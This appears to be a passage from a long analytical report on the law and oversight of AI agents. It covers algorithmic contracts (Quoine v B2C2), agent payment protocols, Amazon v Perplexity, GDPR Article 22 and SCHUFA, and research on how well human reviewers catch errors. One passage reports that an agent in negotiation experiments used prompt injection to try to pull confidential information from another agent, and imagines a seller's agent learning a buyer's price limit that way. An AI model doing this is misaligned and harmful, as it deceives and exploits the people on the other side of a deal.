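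The commission, UNCITRAL, defines an automated system as one that can act without a person having to review its actions or intervene. The same input doesn't have to produce the same output every time, so the definition includes language models. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it. The model law also offers countries a rule on unexpected actions, under which a seller can't rely on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known this. The rule wouldn't help the shopper with the $900 phone, because that is an ordinary price. It might help someone whose agent ordered hundreds of phones for delivery to a small flat.

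### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) deals with a much larger surprise. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. Its quoting program placed orders using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine received no warning because the warning setting was off. Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders.

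Two of Quoine's customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from it. To check whether they could repay, Quoine's software constantly calculated what the ether would cost at the prices in the order book. By the night of 19 April, so few sensible offers were left that the software calculated they could not repay. It therefore started buying ether for them at the best price available.

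B2C2, another market maker, had a program that normally based its prices on the 20 best orders in the book. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written nearly all of the program and knew it would fail without orders to work from, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04. Once the book was almost empty, the program offered ether at 10 bitcoin or just below, which became the best price available.

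In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but Quoine's software spent some 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf because nobody had designed the software to check the balance.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine had warned in a separate statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that this statement had never become part of the contract.

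### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake. If a shop advertises a $1,500 laptop for $15 and a buyer realises that this is an error, the buyer can't hold the shop to the price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

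These rules depend on what the other side knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on an exchange floor, where B2C2 would have known at once that something was wrong. Four of the five judges refused, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs, with no chance to review a deal first.

The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew. A deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to do, so the programmer's reasons for writing it are the closest thing to an intention behind the trade. The court asked whether Boonen, when he chose the fallback price, knew or had reason to know that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. It also considered anything he or B2C2 had learned between the writing of the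 program and the trades, because otherwise a trader who discovered a rival's error could exploit it by leaving the program running.

Boonen passed this test. He had first set the fallback at a very high number, then cut it to 50 and later to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unusual happened, and called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. Boonen could have known of the customers' mistake in advance only if he had foreseen everything from the forgotten program to the forced purchases.

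The majority also found that Pulsar and Tomita's mistake did not invalidate their contracts with B2C2, because they had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work properly, and this was not a term of those contracts. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, but it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin for it in trust. The trial judge had already declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because its value had risen greatly since 2017, and had left damages for a later hearing.

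### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, agreed with the majority on most other issues but would have let Quoine reverse the trades. In his view, any person who saw them would have recognised that something had gone badly wrong. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, describes his test as what would be obvious to a reasonable person aware of the circumstances. Boonen's email supports Mance's view, since Boonen saw there had been a breakdown as soon as he looked.

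The best argument for the majority is that traders need to know which deals are final. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin through nine other exchanges. If courts could undo any trade that looked unreasonable afterwards, every trader with a large loss would have a reason to sue.

At 250 times the market price, though, nearly everyone would expect a reversal. The majority's test is also easy to pass, because almost any fallback price has some innocent purpose. A programmer who never considers how others might lose money is safer under it than one who does. Mance's test seems better for extreme prices, although an exchange can avoid the argument by putting a clear rule in its terms. The American exchanges chose their cutoff only after the flash crash of 2010, too late for traders to plan for it.

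### An agent with no pricing rule

A court could ask Boonen why he chose the number 10, but nobody chooses such a number for a language-model agent. Suppose a hotel accidentally offers a $400 room for $4, and a traveller's agent books it for 30 nights while the traveller is asleep. The booking saves the traveller $11,880, and the hotel wants to cancel.

The programmers are engineers at an AI company who have never heard of the hotel, and the traveller only asked for a cheap room. On a strict reading of Quoine, nobody knew about the mistake, so the traveller could keep the booking. But if a human assistant had noticed the error and made the same booking, a court would normally treat the assistant's knowledge as the traveller's. The strict reading could therefore give people a legal advantage when they delegate to software instead of a person.

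A court could try to avoid this by reading the agent's records. The agent might have written that the price was probably an error and that it should book before the hotel fixed it. This would be useful evidence, but the text a model produces isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted. A company could also reduce its legal risk by deleting such text, which would make other disputes harder to resolve.

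Mance's question is much easier to apply here, because a reasonable person would see that $4 is a mistake whatever kind of software made the booking. The majority's test still works when the user is trying to exploit errors. If the traveller had told the agent to search for rooms whose prices were missing a zero, that instruction would show the same intention the court looked for in Boonen's program.

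Companies have had little success in blaming their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The chatbot's words were on record, but a purchase by an agent can be harder to reconstruct because the shop usually doesn't see what the customer asked the agent for.

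### One purchase through Google's payment protocol

In September 2025, Google and more than 60 other companies announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for recording what a customer has authorised. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stop matching if anyone changes the signed document.

Suppose Nina asks her agent for white running shoes and stays to watch. The agent finds a pair for $110. The shop prepares a basket listing the shoes, size, price and delivery terms, and signs it to confirm that it will sell on those terms. Nina sees the basket on her phone and approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone adds her signature. Google calls the result a cart mandate. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the customer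 was present.

Now suppose the shoes cost $140 and Nina wants them only if the price drops. She signs an intent mandate instead, which might authorize the agent to buy white running shoes in her size for less than $120 before Friday. On Wednesday night the price falls to $110, and the agent buys them while she is asleep. If the shop isn't sure that its shoes match her request, it can require her to come back and confirm.

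Nina is in the loop in the first case, because she approves the actual basket. In the second, she approves only a description and some limits, and is out of the loop when the agent buys. Google calls both approvals "mandates", but only the intent mandate is one in the sense of instructions and limits for an agent.

The shop can produce Nina's signature if she later claims that she never ordered the shoes, and she can point to the signed basket if it sends the wrong size. A purchase made in her absence leaves more room for argument. A bank's software can easily check whether $110 is less than $120, but if the agent bought white tennis shoes, someone has to decide whether they count as running shoes. AP2 supplies the evidence for such a dispute, but the rules of the bank and the card network still largely determine who bears the loss.

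### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced their Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month, along with a way for ChatGPT users to buy from some shops within the chat. The customer confirmed each order, and ChatGPT then passed the shop a payment token, which replaced the card number and worked only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop remained the seller and could refuse the order.

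The card networks had announced their own schemes in April 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token tied to that agent and to the customer's permission. In October 2025, Visa added its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which agents sign their messages to a shop's website so the shop can tell them from malicious bots.

| Scheme | What the customer approves | What the scheme adds |
|---|---|---|
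| Google's AP2 | A particular basket, or limits for a later purchase | A signed record of what the customer authorised |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | Each order, in the chat | A token limited to one shop and one amount |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A particular agent's use of the card | A token tied to that agent |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Nothing extra | A way for shops to recognise approved agents |

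A shop could use several of these together, because they solve different problems. A token limited to $500 would have stopped the $900 phone purchase. Visa's signatures can't do that, because they identify the agent but don't describe its instructions. Only AP2 was designed from the start to keep a signed copy of what an absent customer had asked for.

There is less evidence of use than the announcements suggest. In December 2025, Visa, whose network handles hundreds of millions of payments a day, reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases through agents. In March 2026, OpenAI moved away from its original checkout and let shops use their own. Walmart said that month that customers were about a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website.

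Larger figures often measure something other than deals made by software. Adobe reported that visits to American shopping sites from AI tools rose by almost 700% in the last two months of 2025, but most of those visits were people following links. Businesses seem to be ahead of shoppers in letting software make deals, judging by the purchases on Keelvar's platform in which software acted for both sides.

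### Whether a shop can refuse a customer's agent

A signed mandate is useless if the shop won't deal with the agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Amazon objected before Comet was released. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

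Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop. She thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even when the customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court paused the order about a week later, before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

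On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the court therefore concluded it is the customer who "accesses" Amazon. The judges also worried that a broader reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary customers to prosecution.

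Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Neither description is quite right, because the assistant chooses what to buy but acts with the customer's password and permission.

The ruling makes it harder to say who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that a software industry group supported Amazon's request for a rehearing partly for this reason. If the customer is the one who visits the site, an AI company may try to use the same argument when its agent causes harm there. That argument might not succeed, because the court limited its decision to the evidence before it and to computer-access law.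 MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then relied more on contract law and on blocking agents itself. On 20 September, it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its store. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves.

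At the start of December, in the latest ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The August decision was based on the lack of direct contact between the two companies' servers, so it wouldn't necessarily protect a version of the assistant that worked differently on a phone.

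For now, an American shop probably can't use hacking law to stop an agent that works entirely through a customer's own browser. It can still try to block the agent or close the customer's account for breaking its terms. Few customers would risk losing their Amazon account to save a few minutes of shopping, so shops keep a lot of control.

Amazon has some reasonable objections. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But unlike a delivery app, which makes itself part of the restaurant's business, a shopping agent helps someone who is already a customer.

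Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, because it sells advertising that people see while they browse. Yet it runs a service that uses an agent to buy from other shops' websites, and in January 2026 several small retailers complained that the service had listed their products without asking. If large shops admit only their own assistants, customers will end up negotiating with the help of software that works for the seller.

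### What a signed mandate proves

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers push for a client while still respecting a fair result. The agents might haggle over a purchase, argue with customer service or negotiate a salary.

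One idea was for users to sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, like a power of attorney. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to make it cautious, but not overly cautious, about other agents. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

A signed document would help settle whether the agent had authority. Nina's intent mandate proves that someone with her phone and fingerprint allowed a purchase under $120, and that nobody has changed the limit since. The shop can rely on it if she changes her mind. If the agent spends $200, she can use the mandate against the company that supplied the agent, and perhaps against the shop if it could see the limit.

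The signature doesn't prove that she understood what she signed. Most people understand a price limit, but they may not realise that letting an agent accept "the seller's standard terms" could commit them to a subscription that renews every year. The signature also doesn't prove that she wanted the goods. Even if the Anthropic employee whose agent bought him a second snowboard had signed a clear mandate beforehand, the purchase would still have been within its limits.

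A mandate also can't show whether the other side cheated. According to The Insider's account of the same report, one agent in the negotiation experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues tried to extract confidential information from another with a prompt injection, a message containing instructions designed to change how a language model behaves. If a seller's agent learned Nina's $120 limit this way and raised its price to $119, every signature would still be valid. Nina might have a claim for fraud, but she would first have to find out what had happened.

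### Tests and duties like those for brokers

A human broker owes a client duties that a signed mandate doesn't create. Under American agency law, a person who acts for someone else must generally be loyal, follow instructions and avoid hidden conflicts of interest. A computer program can't owe these duties, because it isn't a legal person. Customers can therefore be bound by what their software does even though no one owes them these duties. The company that supplies the software could accept them, but software companies usually try to limit their liability instead.

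Anthropic's report on Project Swap, its book-trading experiment, suggests borrowing from the rules for brokers. According to Realtid's summary, American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients.

The second test would address the problem that signatures don't solve. Before looking for a flat, for example, an agent could rank ten sample flats and compare its ranking with the client's. The agents in the book swap often misjudged people's preferences, so many of them would probably fail a test like this and need to ask more questions. The test would also take time, which people might accept for a flat but not for a pair of shoes.

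Licensing would be harder to copy. A broker changes little in the months after passing an exam, but a company may replace the model behind its agent in that time, so a regulator would have to repeat the exam after each major update. An agent also has no career to lose for cheating a client, as a broker does, so the penalty would have to fall on the company. Large companies could afford repeated exams more easily than small ones, which might leave customers with fewer agents to choose from.

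A duty to seek the best price would be easier to enforce, at least for standard goods. A regulator could compare what an agent paid with other offers available at the time, much as regulators already check stockbrokers' trades. This would catch an agent that favoured shops paying it a commission. The comparison would be less useful where shops block agents, because the best offer might be on a website the agent wasn't allowed to visit.

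## Whether human approval and review restore control, 2016 to 2026

Duties like a broker's would apply to the company that supplies an agent, but legislators have more often tried to control automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example.

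Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So a lender that can show it needs instant automated decisions may refuse an applicant without human involvement, as long as someone will look at the case on request.

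The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because a company can add a person who approves whatever the software proposes. In 2023, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

### The SCHUFA judgment

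It is harder to say who made a decision when the software belongs to one company and the person works for another. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan.

OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to reveal which facts it had used and how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But lenders generally can't explain a score, because they receive only the result.

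The court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have explained the score. An automated step can therefore count as a decision even if a person handles the next step.

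Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is clearly covered by the ruling. If a bank refused 60% of low-scoring applicants after looking at their payslips, a court would have to decide whether the score still played a determining role. The ruling didn't ban credit scores. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception.

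*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which an Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. In February 2025, the CJEU decided that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

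EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under a European Commission proposal, Article 22 of the GDPR would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states left the change out of a draft compromise. Britain has already replaced the article in its own version of the GDPR, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

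### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention but does not specify what the human needs to be useful. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems the act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their results, override them and stop them. The article also requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software's suggestions. Under another article, the organisation using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

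These duties were due to start in August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment that delayed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, explained in March that the EU was handling changes to the AI Act separately from its other digital reforms so that it could extend the deadlines in time.

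Even then, Article 14 will not cover most bargaining between programs, because the high-risk list doesn't include systems that set ordinary shop prices, handle company purchasing or buy shoes for a shopper.

### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It bars California employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

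National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which an employer's software flags a worker as chronically absent. A human reviewer reads the worker's file and finds that the absences were protected leave. The employer then can't use the software's result as a reason to fire the worker.

This works because the reviewer has information that the software lacked. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a result using the same data that produced it. If the attendance system wrongly recorded a worker as absent, a reviewer who rechecks the attendance records will see the same wrong entry. Interviewing the worker's supervisor would be a better check, which the law allows but doesn't require.

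The law doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer could argue that a manager considered a score along with other things. If this argument is accepted, the employer doesn't have to corroborate the result or tell the worker in writing that it relied on software. Without that notice, the worker may never learn that there was a score, which could make the argument difficult to dispute.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it would have imposed notification duties even on businesses that used harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Most drivers for ride-hailing apps in California are contractors, so a case like the one in Amsterdam would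 probably fall outside the new law.

Workers can't sue under the act themselves. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, lists the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as the enforcers.

### How well people catch a program's mistakes

All these laws depend on a reviewer noticing when a program's decision is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments should supervise their software. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and some required their involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight these policies called for. He also argued that the policies could do harm, because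 the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad program.

He would instead require an agency to show beforehand that the program is suitable and that its staff can actually supervise it, and then to submit this evidence for public review. This seems sensible, though it would be fairer to compare the program and its supervisor with officials working alone, who also make mistakes.

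Newer experiments mostly support Green's doubts. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates from sets of résumés. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured candidates of a particular race. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. People who saw biased recommendations chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time.

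These participants weren't professional recruiters. When two candidates are equally good, following a recommendation doesn't look like a mistake. The bias shows only in the totals, so even an attentive reviewer who sees one set of résumés at a time might miss it.

Doctors also have trouble with convincing mistakes. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given correct advice. The trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice, because every doctor was offered advice.

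Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong automated suggestions, but they still often are. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

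People may also review less carefully when rejecting a suggestion makes more work for them. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check a program's suggestions in a data-labelling task. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying them for accuracy made no consistent difference. A manager who refuses to corroborate a firing in California may also face extra work, because he then has to investigate the worker's attendance or defend his refusal.

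Some experiments have found that people do not especially defer to software. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, and found that they followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer who trusts a program as much as they would a human expert will still approve many of its mistakes.

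Human review seems to work best when the reviewer is better at the task than the software or has different information. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. This suggests that reviewers should seek information the software lacks, for example by phoning an applicant or reading a missing file, rather than simply repeat its calculation.

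Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that some of its own staff feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code.

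### The moral crumple zone

When a program fails, people tend to blame whoever was meant to be watching it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a paper she circulated in 2016 and published in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the person watching the program absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

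One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators, who had not designed the panel, mistakenly thought the valve was shut and reduced the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse.

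In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian who would cross its path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving, and it had reduced the number of people in its test cars from two to one. Prosecutors found in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

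Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. They also criticised Uber for not guarding against driver inattention, which is predictable when a car nearly always drives itself safely. Vasquez faced consequences for the crash, but she could not have explained why the software didn't brake.

Inc. Russia reports a similar warning about office work from a Drexel University professor. When employees check AI output for months and their checks almost never change the result, they get used to approving it, yet their employer still expects them to step in and take responsibility when the AI fails.

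When an automated system fails, blame doesn't always fall on the staff on duty. Investigators traced the decisions behind Robodebt and Knight Capital's trading losses back well beyond them. The Robodebt inquiry criticised ministers and senior officials, and Knight Capital paid for its losses itself. A company could make decisions harder to trace back this way by putting a reviewer's name on each one.

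### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose an employee has to approve 400 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes 3 hours and 20 minutes without a break. Thirty seconds is long enough to compare a price with a limit, but software can do that better. If each action needs five minutes of real checking, the work takes more than 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, and at that rate the employee would finish in eight minutes.

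Anthropic ran into this problem in its own offices. In an October 2026 report, it estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half their working time to read everything their agents produced, according to Inc. Russia. That is four hours of an eight-hour day, somewhat more than the 400 approvals would take. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the report drew on internal data and 17 interviews, and one engineer described facing "an army of Claudes". Anthropic's staff use agents far more than most people do, so the estimate is more an indication of what ordinary offices may face later than of what they face now.

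Slow approvals also delay work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* notes that Anthropic's agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An employer who sees how long agents wait will have a strong reason to remove approvals.

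Users often remove approval steps themselves. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that people sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission. In a February 2026 study of its coding agent, Anthropic found that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which may be a better use of their attention if they can recognise trouble in time.

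An employer cannot easily tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. If four of 400 actions are wrong, someone who approves all of them without reading is right 99% of the time. Airports occasionally insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them. An employer could plant errors in the same way and measure how many its reviewers catch.

### What other safeguards catch and miss

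Approval of every action is only one way to limit an agent, and the alternatives fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A single action that is obviously wrong | Plausible mistakes, and anything the reviewer is too tired to read |
| Approving a plan | A misunderstood goal, or a step the person would never allow | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and surprises on the way |
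| Spending limit | A loss above the limit | Unwanted or overpriced purchases below it |
| Checking a random sample | Errors that happen often | Rare errors, and most individual mistakes |
| Automatic pause | A sudden change in prices, volume or behaviour | A steady error that looks normal |
| Log of each decision | Nothing at the time, but it helps to trace a known error | Errors that nobody investigates |
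| Appeal to a person | A wrong result that someone contests | Wrong results that people accept or never hear about |

Approving plans makes better use of time than approving each action. If the 400 actions belong to 20 tasks, the same 3 hours and 20 minutes allow ten minutes for each plan. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode in which the user can edit and approve a plan before the agent acts. This fits how people already work with the agent. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

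When a person approves an agent's plan, problems the plan didn't cover can still come up. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent is submitting travel expenses when the company's system flags a hotel bill as too high. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it pauses and asks whether to look up the policy. Anthropic's agent checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Plan approval depends on these check-ins, because an agent that doesn't notice an unexpected problem will carry on as though the person had approved it.

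Spending limits don't depend on anyone's attention, but they have to cap total spending as well as each purchase, as Kasbah's overspending guests found. They also don't prevent harm that costs the principal no money, such as sending a landlord a rude message or wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

Sampling replaces many shallow checks with a few thorough ones. Suppose the employee picks 20 of the 400 actions at random and spends ten minutes on each, which again takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 5% of all actions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error that day is

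1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%, assuming that a thorough check always reveals an error. Over five days it rises to more than 99%. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the chance over those five days is below 10%. Sampling is therefore good at showing that a program has a common fault, but 95% of the actions take effect with no check at all. It suits cheap, reversible decisions such as restocking office paper. For firing people, an employer should check every case.

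Automatic pauses work well when trouble is sudden, as circuit breakers do in financial markets. Robodebt would probably never have triggered one, because it produced large numbers of wrong debts every week and they looked normal. Pauses are also easier to build for one system than for many that interact. In Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet*, the entrepreneur Faisal Hoque says that a kill switch is possible for a particular application but not for a whole connected network.

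A log lets someone reconstruct a decision if it records the data the program received, the version of the program, its output and what the reviewer did. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record logs automatically, and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a person who discovers a mistake a year later. People affected by a decision also need access to the information. SCHUFA presumably knew how it had calculated OQ's score, but that did not help her while it could refuse to explain the calculation.

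An appeal brings in the one person with a strong reason to look for the mistake, who often knows facts missing from the software's data. It works much better if the reviewer has the time and authority to change the result, and if the decision doesn't take effect until the appeal is over. A fired worker who wins after six months has still gone that long without pay. Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision, but doesn't explicitly require the reviewer to be independent of whoever made it. The notice under California's law only has to name someone the worker can contact for more information, and that person doesn't need the power to reinstate the worker.

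## The argument that people lose influence through many separate delegations, 2016 to 2026

Spending limits, logs and appeals each control one system at a time. Since 2016, several researchers have argued that people could lose their influence over the economy and government even if every system did what its owner wanted, because people had handed over so many decisions. Others expect cheap agents to give people more influence by letting them bargain over matters that companies and officials now settle without them.

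### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, wrote about the growing use of algorithms in public decisions. He uses "algocracy" to mean a situation in which these algorithms limit people's chances to take part in and understand the decisions.

Danaher modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund accepts that some people probably know better than others which laws work, but argues that this doesn't mean they should rule, because everyone else can reasonably object to obeying people merely for being right more often. Danaher argues that a program's decisions can similarly lack legitimacy if the people who have to obey them can't follow the reasons, even if those decisions are better than the ones officials would make.

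A decision can be hidden or opaque. SCHUFA's credit scores were hidden because the company refused to explain them, which a court could order it to do. A decision is opaque if people would not understand it even after full disclosure. Danaher considers opacity at least as serious as secrecy, although secrecy gets more attention.

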